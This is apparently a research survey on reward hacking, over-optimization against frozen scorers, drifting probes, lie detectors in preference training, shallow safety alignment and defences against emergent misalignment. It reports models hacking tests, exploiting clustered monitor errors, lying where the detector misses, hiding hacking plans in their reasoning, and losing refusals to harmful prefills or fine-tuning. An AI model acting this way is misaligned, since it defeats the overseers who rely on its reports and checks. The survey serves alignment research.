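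The location of the drift suggests that it is not an ordinary by-product of reinforcement learning. Probes at other layers, which played no part in training, showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and a slight rise in scores at layers 27 and 35. Drift was also somewhat larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, though the correlation was only 0.24 in magnitude. When the researchers dropped flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them, they found no drift, although some of those runs still learned to hack through wording.

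Under the strongest penalties, which rose in proportion to the probe's score and carried twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs collapsed into useless output, such as a program that just returned its input. Drift averaged −0.62 across the runs that collapsed when trained against probes.

Probe scores can drift without concealing any hacking. In one run, a low threshold caused the probe to flag about 60% of programs early in training, although none of them exploited the tests. By step 400, scores had fallen by about 0.2 and the probe flagged almost nothing. Hacking never appeared in this run, so the drift had removed false alarms, but it might also cause the probe to miss a later exploit.

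In the other two environments, the first versions of the probe penalty did not reduce hacking. Lowering the threshold, using easier questions and dropping flagged answers brought the hacking rate on medical questions 22.4 percentage points below that of unmonitored training. With similar changes, the rate for biographies was only 9 points lower than without monitoring. The biography probe had caught 68% of invented claims in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning.

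### Why the experiments differ

The coding runs show that detaching the score doesn't guarantee stable readings, which Wong and colleagues note contradicts Taufeeque and colleagues' result. But detaching did help in the number game from the section on frozen readers, where the original probe lost far less accuracy with a detached score than with an attached one.

One likely reason for the difference is how long the bad behaviour lasted. In the number game, cheating soon became rare, which left few cheating responses for training to favour. In most of the coding runs, exploits became dominant and kept earning rewards for many of the 400 steps, so training could keep favouring the ones that the probe scored lowest. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on the exploit drifted on new seeds even though it suppressed hacking.

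The probes differed too. Fel and colleagues used a linear probe and compared its scores across 32 responses to the same prompt, so a change in the activations that lowers all 32 scores equally doesn't change the penalties. The coding runs used a small neural network with a fixed threshold, so the same change can lower every score below the threshold and remove the penalty.

Finally, Fel and colleagues reported balanced accuracy for the number game, whereas the other group measured drift, which is a change in the probe's score. An average drift of −0.24 could mean that every score fell equally, which a new threshold would correct. It could also mean that only the scores of exploits fell, in which case the probe might no longer distinguish them from other behaviour. Developers who find drift therefore need to check the probe on labelled examples before deciding whether to move the threshold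 or replace the probe.

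## How a fixed scorer fails as optimization increases

Representation drift can't affect a frozen scorer that reads only finished text, but the scorer's mistakes also stay fixed, and the model can learn to exploit them over many training steps. Several groups have measured how far a model can be optimized against a frozen scorer before the behaviour the scorer is meant to improve starts getting worse.

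### Gold and proxy rewards

Measuring this with human judges would take a new round of judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

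With either method, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, these formulas fit the gold reward:

> best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)
>
> reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · ln d)

Gold reward is scaled so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. Roughly, α measures how fast optimization helps, and β measures how fast the benefit declines. Here β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

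One prompt in the data is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top response was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Scores on single questions don't follow the smooth average curve. The pothole result also shows that the gold model's scores can be questionable, and the experiment can't measure the harm done when the labels differ from what people want.

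### Where the curve peaks

Gao and colleagues give their coefficients only in graphs, so these numbers are illustrative. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope of the best-of-n curve is 1 − 0.4d, which reaches zero at d = 2.5. This is a divergence of 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 responses. The peak gain is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25 standard deviations. The gain falls to 1.16 at n = 60,000 and would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak gain and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs.

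The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β · d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79.

In the reinforcement learning runs, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while α stayed nearly the same. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did no better than one, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave a clear improvement. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

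Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, so a KL limit tuned on best-of-n sampling is little help in deciding when to stop a reinforcement learning run.

### Why the gold reward falls

Noise alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Among responses with a proxy score x above average, the true reward is on average above its own mean by

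> x · Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)]

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is real. Harder selection wastes half its effort, but it never makes the true reward go down. (The heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier break this rule.)

True quality falls only if the scorer's errors grow as the policy moves away from the text the scorer was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may reward length without limit, and a policy optimized against it will eventually write answers that are far too long. They attribute the β term mostly to errors of this kind and interpret its decline in larger reward models as improved robustness.

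Correcting a single scorer error by hand may not help much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train no separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

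### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at any given divergence from the initial policy, but the gold reward at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early.

This result is compatible with the chatbot experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, where adding a KL penalty turned a large loss of true reward into a small gain. They compared finished runs, and a run with no penalty can continue far past the point where true reward peaks. Stopping at the peak would work as well as the penalty, but developers can find the peak only by measuring true reward. They also need some such measurement to choose the penalty's weight. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be sensitive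 to the training settings, and their algorithm already limited how much the policy could change in each update.

The formula also implies that retraining the reward model between rounds raises the final gold reward. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the increase over a single run is β · d · ln k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run to d = 8 gains 1.35, while four rounds of d = 2 together gain 5.8. This estimate is surely too optimistic. In the four-round experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, the gains flattened after three rounds.

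### How much data a given amount of optimization needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that

> gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

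The part with K is the square-root bound from the section on reference models. The part with M comes from counting the relevant responses in the comparisons. In the model, every response has its own independent reward, so a comparison carries no information about responses outside it. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most σ√(2 ln N) above the average. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.001, about 600 labelled responses are relevant to a prompt. The second limit is then the lower one above 6.4 nats, and further divergence brings no gain. Ten times as much data raises that threshold by only 2.3 nats.

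Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't show which of the two curves is right. With noise-free labels, the square-root curve fit the larger proxies better. The trend also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

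The theory predicts where the gains stop but not how far the reward falls afterwards. The proof that the limit is achievable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimizing such a proxy too hard brings no benefit but does no harm. Real reward models extrapolate from one response to another, which lets them do better than the counting argument predicts but also makes them repeat the same mistakes across many responses. The experiments did not train a policy, so they don't cover the long training runs in which over-optimization does the most damage.

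Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the reward. The pass rate on those tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests, which were not used in training, peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

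A scorer's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will withstand optimization. Wong and colleagues showed this in their coding environment with simulated monitors, which were given the correct label for each program (exploit or not) and flipped it at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Because the errors were random, they had no pattern to exploit. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the real judge and probe at suppressing reward hacking and improving performance, even where the real monitor had been at least as accurate before training (the judge's accuracy was 86%).

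A short sum explains part of this. An exploit earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flagged program loses 3. A monitor with 90% accuracy flags 90% of exploits, so cheating earns on average

> 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

A policy that tries to solve the problem succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage when hacking usually breaks out. It also loses 3 points in the 10% of cases where the monitor flags it wrongly:

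> 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Trying pays better. The same sum can be worked for other monitors, including the real judge, which before training flagged 67% of exploits and 3.5% of other programs:

| Monitor | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accuracy | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accuracy | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| Real judge, at its accuracy before training | 1.48 | 1.45 |
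| Real judge, on exploits it always misses | 3.5 | 1.45 |

With random errors, the two options break even at an accuracy of about 82%, so a monitor with 70% accuracy should leave cheating as the better option. The real monitors did no better, and the last row suggests why. A monitor that misses 10% of exploits at random still catches 90% of each kind. But if a real monitor's misses all fall on one kind of exploit, a policy that learns to write that kind escapes the penalty entirely.

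Developers can't build the simulated monitors, because these work by corrupting a right answer that is already known. But the comparison does suggest testing whether a monitor's errors cluster, as well as counting them. The calculation also suggests raising the expected reward for honest work. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, which the policy could solve more often, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking instead of 100%, and the hacking in those runs appeared about 70 steps later.

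Even perfect labels can fail if they are too narrow. In one set of ten runs, Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every successful exploit from training, but reward hacking still emerged in four. The labels did not cover failed attempts to overwrite the tests, or correct programs that overwrote them needlessly, so training kept reinforcing both.

### Judges during training

Most runs that used the Qwen judge as a penalty ended in reward hacking. The judge made more mistakes when the text around an exploit had certain features, and those features became more common in runs with the penalty. One appeared in 5% of exploits in unmonitored runs and 29% under the judge, and another rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature's correlation with the judge's errors was only a few hundredths.

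Other judges made some of the same mistakes. In three of these runs, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges from other developers, which were not used in that training, fell by 30 to 34% on the same responses. A reserve judge from another developer may therefore give less independent protection than its different origin suggests.

More capable judges lost less accuracy when used to train policies, although the test beforehand had not predicted this. GLM 5.1 and the Qwen judge had almost the same accuracy at the start, 85% and 86%. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of problems, while those trained with the Qwen judge solved 12.7%, barely more than before training. Letting the judges reason before answering helped the Qwen judge but hurt GLM 5.1.

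In the other two environments, better design was enough. With a lower threshold, easier problems and a more capable judge, the rate of reward hacking on medical questions was 23.2 percentage points lower than in unmonitored training, without reducing performance. For biographies it was 86.2 points lower, which eliminated the hacking. About 32% of the factual claims in those biographies were correct, compared with 11% in unmonitored runs and 49% in runs whose reward had no loophole.

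### Lie detectors in preference training

A scorer's errors can also reach the policy indirectly, through the labels that train a reward model. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using about 65,000 questions, each paired with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information the model has been given. They assumed that ordinary labellers prefer a lie they don't notice. A linear probe on the original Llama-3.1-8B flags suspected lies, and an expensive expert reviews them. An unnoticed lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1, and a caught lie −1. These values set how often a labeller prefers one answer to the other, so an unnoticed lie beats the truth 73% of the time.

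The detector is not used after labelling. A reward model learns from the labels, and GRPO then trains the policy against the reward model. How often the policy lied depended sharply on the share of lies the detector caught. Policies lied in 8% of their answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. The change came at a detection rate of around 70 to 75%, below which more than 85% of answers were deceptive.

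That threshold is much higher than random errors would produce. If the detector catches a share t of lies and its misses are unpredictable, a lie is worth 2 − 3t points on average, which is less than the truth once t exceeds one third. Policies kept lying against detectors that caught twice that share, presumably because they had learned which lies the detector misses. When Cundy and Gleave trained a more powerful reward model to predict the assigned values directly, policies generally lied more at the same detector accuracy, because a better model of flawed labels also reproduces the flaws better.

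Exploration mattered as much as the detector's accuracy. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on a fixed set of answers, without sampling new ones. With this method and realistic detectors, deception stayed below 25% and rose gradually as the detector got worse. GRPO compares several of the policy's own answers to each question, so the policy gets direct feedback on which lies succeed.

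The third factor was the KL penalty toward a mostly honest reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell toward zero as the penalty's weight β increased. With β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed, and at the lowest weights the answers shrank to a fixed template. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal divergence, whereas here a stronger penalty reduced deception just by keeping the policy closer to a model that rarely lied.

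Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, strong regularization toward a trusted model, training on fixed answers where possible, and separate monitors that play no part in labelling. They doubt that strong regularization is practical for the largest models, because developers now train reasoning models with ever smaller KL weights. They used a single dataset and started from models that earlier training had already made fairly honest. Model size, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, showed no clear effect.

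In the policy that lied 93% of the time, most answers scored just below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught these lies but also raised more false alarms.

### Cases that developers have reported

AI companies have run into these problems in their own training. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and co-authors penalized a model whenever a monitor read the model's written reasoning and found a plan to hack the reward. According to Cundy and Gleave's summary, the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Wong and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such a penalty can hide the reasoning behind the hacking without stopping it.

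Their list of reward hacks from the training of leading models includes sycophancy, which OpenAI described in GPT-4o in April 2025, and a fascination with goblins, which OpenAI traced in a post a year later. It also includes cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test data, which Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The goblins resemble the word "galactic", which spread through the stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment. Both are harmless habits that show a policy has found something its scorer overrates. Sycophancy is harder to spot from the reward alone, because people may like the answers that mislead them.

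### Making the scorer pessimistic

A KL penalty doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge". The alternative is to correct the reward before training starts, so that it underrates answers whose quality the data can't establish. Suppose a familiar answer has an estimated reward of 2, give or take 0.1, and a strange one has 3, give or take 2. An ordinary scorer ranks the strange answer higher, but a pessimistic one compares the low ends of the ranges, 1.9 and 1, and ranks the familiar answer higher.

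Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, get this effect without estimating any uncertainties. They start from an ordinary reward model r and train it further to minimize

> [average r of the best-of-n responses − average r of the reference model's responses] + β · (error in predicting the human comparisons)

At each step, the first term lowers the score of whichever of 64 responses the current reward model scores highest. The second term counteracts this when the human comparisons support a high score. Responses that score well only through extrapolation have no such support, so their scores drop. After this process, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains.

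They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with policies and reward models of 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared the policy's summaries with human ones:

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate, divergence | Without KL penalty: win rate, divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2%, 9.2 | 7.2%, 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0%, 11.6 | 40.8%, 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy failed badly when trained with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty gave a lower score than either alone, so the penalty was ruling out good policies. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0 for direct preference optimization.

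The case for replacing the KL penalty is weaker than the 7.2% suggests. On summaries, the best pessimistic run beat the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by only 0.6 points in win rate against human summaries. In best-of-n sampling, pessimism raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 responses, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128. A pessimistic scorer may underrate good answers of a kind missing from the labelled data, and neither task depends much on finding such answers.

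Xu and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data covers, provided the true reward is bounded and the reward model could represent it. But picking the best of 64 responses moves a policy at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, and the policy trained without a KL penalty moved 114. The proof doesn't cover a policy that has moved that far, so the claim that a pessimistic scorer doesn't need a KL penalty is supported only by two experiments with small models.

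## Is the penalty measured where behaviour changes?

A penalty restrains a model only on the prompts and tokens where developers compute it, and during training they usually watch its average over all of them. The model's behaviour can change completely on a few of them without changing that average much.

### Small averages and large changes

Suppose one type of prompt makes up one in ten thousand training prompts, and training changes the model's responses to those prompts by 20 nats but changes nothing else. Twenty nats is enough to make a response nearly certain when the reference model would write it about twice in a billion attempts. Yet the change adds only 20/10,000 = 0.002 nats to the average over all training prompts.

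The KL bounds from the section on reference models still hold. With an average KL of 0.002 nats, the overall share of any kind of response can move by at most 3.2 percentage points, and this change moves it by only 0.01 points. But the bound applies to the whole mix of prompts, so it does little to limit how much the responses to a rare prompt can change.

If the model gets its extra reward on the same rare prompts where its behaviour changes, their rarity shrinks the reward and the penalty equally, so the best policy for those prompts is the same as if they were common. When the reward comes from other prompts, rarity shrinks only the penalty. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the change is 0.0002, so the training objective still improves if the change is a side effect of something that raises the average reward by more than that. If the data used to compute the penalty contain no such prompts,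 the change adds no penalty.

Averaging over tokens hides changes in the same way. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, given the text so far. If the divergence is 6 nats at the first token of a 300-token answer and zero at the rest, the average is 0.02 nats per token.

### Whose text, and which model comes first

When a penalty is computed on responses sampled from the current policy, as in RLHF, a new behaviour raises the penalty as soon as it appears in those samples. But the penalty doesn't measure how the policy would continue an opening that it never writes itself.

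A fixed set of texts can include both such openings and prompts that rarely come up in training, but it misses new behaviour outside those texts. PRISM's reference sequences and the harmless exchanges in Libon and colleagues' probe runs have this limitation.

The order of the two models in the formula decides which changes are expensive. Suppose a behaviour goes from one response in a million to one in ten, or the other way round:

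| Change | Policy first, KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Reference first, KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour rises from 1 in a million to 10% | 1.06 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Old behaviour falls from 10% to 1 in a million | 0.11 nats | 1.06 nats |

When the policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, as in RLHF, a model that adds safety warnings to a tenth of its answers can stop adding them with very little penalty. Even dropping a behaviour that appeared in half of all responses adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. When the reference model comes first, as in GRPO's reversed penalty, an exploit can spread to a tenth of the responses with an equally small penalty.

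### Safety in the first few tokens

Whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with safety training. The model began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, without that training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2%.

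The divergence between the safety-trained and base models on a fixed set of harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly changed how answers begin, and had not much changed how the model continues a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to RLHF scoring the model's own responses. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, those responses almost never begin harmfully, so RLHF hardly ever penalizes what would follow a harmful opening. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model completed it harmfully 42% of the time.

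Fixed data can fill that gap. Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 harmful requests. In half the cases, the training answer began with part of a harmful response and then switched to a refusal. The 42% fell to 3%, and the divergence from the base model grew at later tokens. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Later fine-tuning also does its damage at the early tokens. Training the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the first few tokens changed most. Harmless data can have a similar but milder effect. After ten steps of training on dialogue summarization, the rate was 22%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model tends to begin with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces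 large gradients at the first tokens, which may also disrupt refusals.

Their remedy holds early tokens more tightly than later ones. Let Δₜ be the log-probability that the original chat model gives to the training example's token t, minus the log-probability that the current model gives it. The loss at that token is

> (2/βₜ) · ln[1 + exp(βₜ · Δₜ)]

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2/[1 + exp(−βₜ · Δₜ)]. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than under the original model. When the log-probability has risen by 2, the factor is 0.04 if βₜ is 2, but 0.90 if βₜ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They show that the same loss follows from a KL-regularized objective with a separate weight at each position.

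They compared this with uniform weights on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Constraint during fine-tuning | Harmful answers after training on harmful examples | Harmful answers after training on summaries | Summary score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 23.4% | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| Strong on the first five tokens, weak afterwards | 4.6% | 3.2% | 50.1 | 37.4 |
| Uniform, β = 0.1 | 86.2% | 3.9% | 51.7 | 39.4 |
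| Uniform, β = 0.5 | 7.2% | 3.5% | 49.8 | 34.8 |
| Uniform, β = 2 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 42.5 | 2.1 |

A uniform constraint weak enough not to interfere with the task gave almost no protection against the harmful examples, while one strong enough to block them pushed the mathematics score far below the model's initial 25.5. But the weighted version and a uniform β of 0.5 differed by only 2.6 points on both harmful answers and mathematics. Every version worked for the harmless summaries. All the constrained runs also started with a gradually rising learning rate, which Qi and colleagues found helpful on its own.

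The right positions may differ in other models. Llama-2-7B-Chat starts answering immediately, whereas a model that reasons first may settle on refusing or complying much later in its text. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects particular vocabulary tokens instead of positions. It compares a safety-trained model with its base model on harmful questions, picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and constrains those during fine-tuning.

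### Defences against emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the unwanted change appears on prompts unrelated to the training data, which makes it a hard test for any anchor. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked the model 24 open-ended questions, and a judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. They also measured how well the model had learned the narrow bad behaviour, which a selective defence should leave intact.

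The KL penalty compares the model with its original version on the fine-tuning data. LDIFS, the feature-distance penalty from the 2023 paper on preserving features, penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations, measured here at every fifth layer on the same data. Interleaving adds harmless instruction-following examples equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data. Two further defences push the model towards the bad trait during training so that its weights don't have to produce it. One adds an "evil" direction to the activations, and the other, inoculation prompting, tells the model to be malicious.

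These are the averages over the four tasks:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
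| Interleaving, original model's own answers | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty removed about nine tenths of the broad misalignment and almost half of the narrow learning. It also hindered learning on harmless tasks that departed far from the model's usual behaviour. In one synthetic algebra task, the operators swap meanings, so a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% on the three levels with swapped operators. With the KL penalty, the model stayed at 0 to 1%, where it had started.

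The penalty had no such downside on a more realistic task. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model started at 66% accuracy. It rose to 91% without a penalty and 88% with a penalty weight of 0.1, but fell to 61% with a weight of 1. On the same task, accuracy was only 38% with the "evil" direction and 91% with 5% interleaved data.

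LDIFS had almost no effect. It didn't change the algebra scores either, so the penalty was probably too weak to restrain the model. Kaczér and colleagues tried weights up to 1 and saw hardly any difference between them, but the effect of a much larger weight is unknown.

A penalty on activations can work if it covers the right ones. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for features that produce misalignment when amplified and reduce it when suppressed. They chose 20 features, all at layer 20 of 32, and penalized any movement of these features in the harmful direction, relative to a frozen copy reading the same text. Across six kinds of bad advice, this reduced broad misalignment by 93% and narrow learning by about 4%, a better trade-off than their KL penalty. Penalizing random features did not work, and a version applied at the last layer was much weaker.

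### Moving the anchor away from the task

The KL penalty in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments applies on the very examples the model is supposed to learn from, so it opposes the lesson directly. Interleaving the original model's own answers amounts to a KL anchor in a different place. If responses y come from the frozen model, the ordinary training loss on them is

> average of −ln π(y) = KL(π_ref ‖ π) + entropy of π_ref

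The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the divergence with the reference model as the first argument. This divergence is measured on general prompts instead of on the task.

Both anchors removed most of the broad misalignment, but only the KL penalty, which was measured on the task data, interfered much with learning the task. On the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, it cut broad misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8% and narrow learning from 44.4% to 18.7%. With interleaved answers, broad misalignment fell to 5.1% and narrow learning only to 42.9%. The two methods also differ in strength and probably in the direction of the divergence, and the figures come from single runs, so where the penalty is measured may not explain the whole difference.

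The best interleaving method chooses examples on which misaligned models diverge from the aligned model. For each candidate answer, Kaczér and colleagues measured how much worse a few deliberately misaligned models predicted it than the aligned model did, and kept the answers with the largest relative gap. They discarded refusals, which ranked high but made the trained model less coherent. The misaligned models came from the other three domains, so the method didn't require advance knowledge of the harmful data.

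*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread easily between subjects when the task stayed the same, such as tutoring, but much less from tutoring to critique, even when the subjects were similar. A reference set that covers many subjects but only one type of task could therefore miss much of the misalignment that appears in other tasks.

General prompts can also miss misalignment that appears when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, the rate was 25%. With 20% insecure code, it was still 22%.

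Kaczér and colleagues used an even larger share of harmful data in their interleaved runs, about 95%. The models from those runs could have the same hidden misalignment, and an average over general questions might not reveal it.

### Suppressed or changed?

A frozen anchor might lead training to a different solution that stays narrow once the penalty is removed, or it might only hold back a broad solution that training still favours. Soligo and co-authors (2026) tested this by removing the penalty. They found that a KL penalty can confine misalignment to the narrow task, but that broad misalignment returns after minimal training without it, as Kaczér and colleagues summarize the result. Soligo and co-authors also found that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and takes a smaller change to the weights.

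A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Let a be a weight that makes the model harmful everywhere and b one that makes it harmful only on the task, and suppose the task is fully learned when 2a + b = 1. Ordinary training from zero moves a twice as fast as b and ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, so the broad weight contributes 80% of the total. If a penalty instead holds a at zero and stops training early, at b = 0.8, some error remains. Training further without the penalty then moves both weights, and a rises to 0.08. If b had reached 1 before the penalty was removed, no error would remain and a would stay at zero. In Kaczér and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty left a lot of error because the narrow task was only about half learned.

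Changing the course of training doesn't seem to be enough to find a narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None meaningfully reduced broad misalignment at the same or lower training loss.

Broad misalignment can also return while the penalty is still on, as it gradually did when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass over the data, even at high penalty weights. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one didn't prevent this. Substituting the original model's layer-20 activations during generation eliminated it, so the cause lay at that layer or earlier. A new search there found neighbouring features that could also drive the behaviour. Training had used these instead of the 20 features penalized at first, and penalizing both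 sets kept misalignment lower. Nadaf reports no such return in a second pass when a projection removed the whole persona subspace, but that projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

The exact rates in all these experiments should be treated with some caution, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they shift substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of their scoring with a larger judge, the absolute figures changed but the ranking of defences did not. Claims about how fast misalignment comes and goes also need caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. With lengths matched, training could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

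Soligo and co-authors' test is easy to repeat. A developer switches the penalty off, trains the model briefly on the same task, and asks it the general questions again, along with some that resemble the training data. A company that keeps control of its model can leave the penalty on through every later stage of training, but once it releases the weights, other people decide whether to use a penalty.
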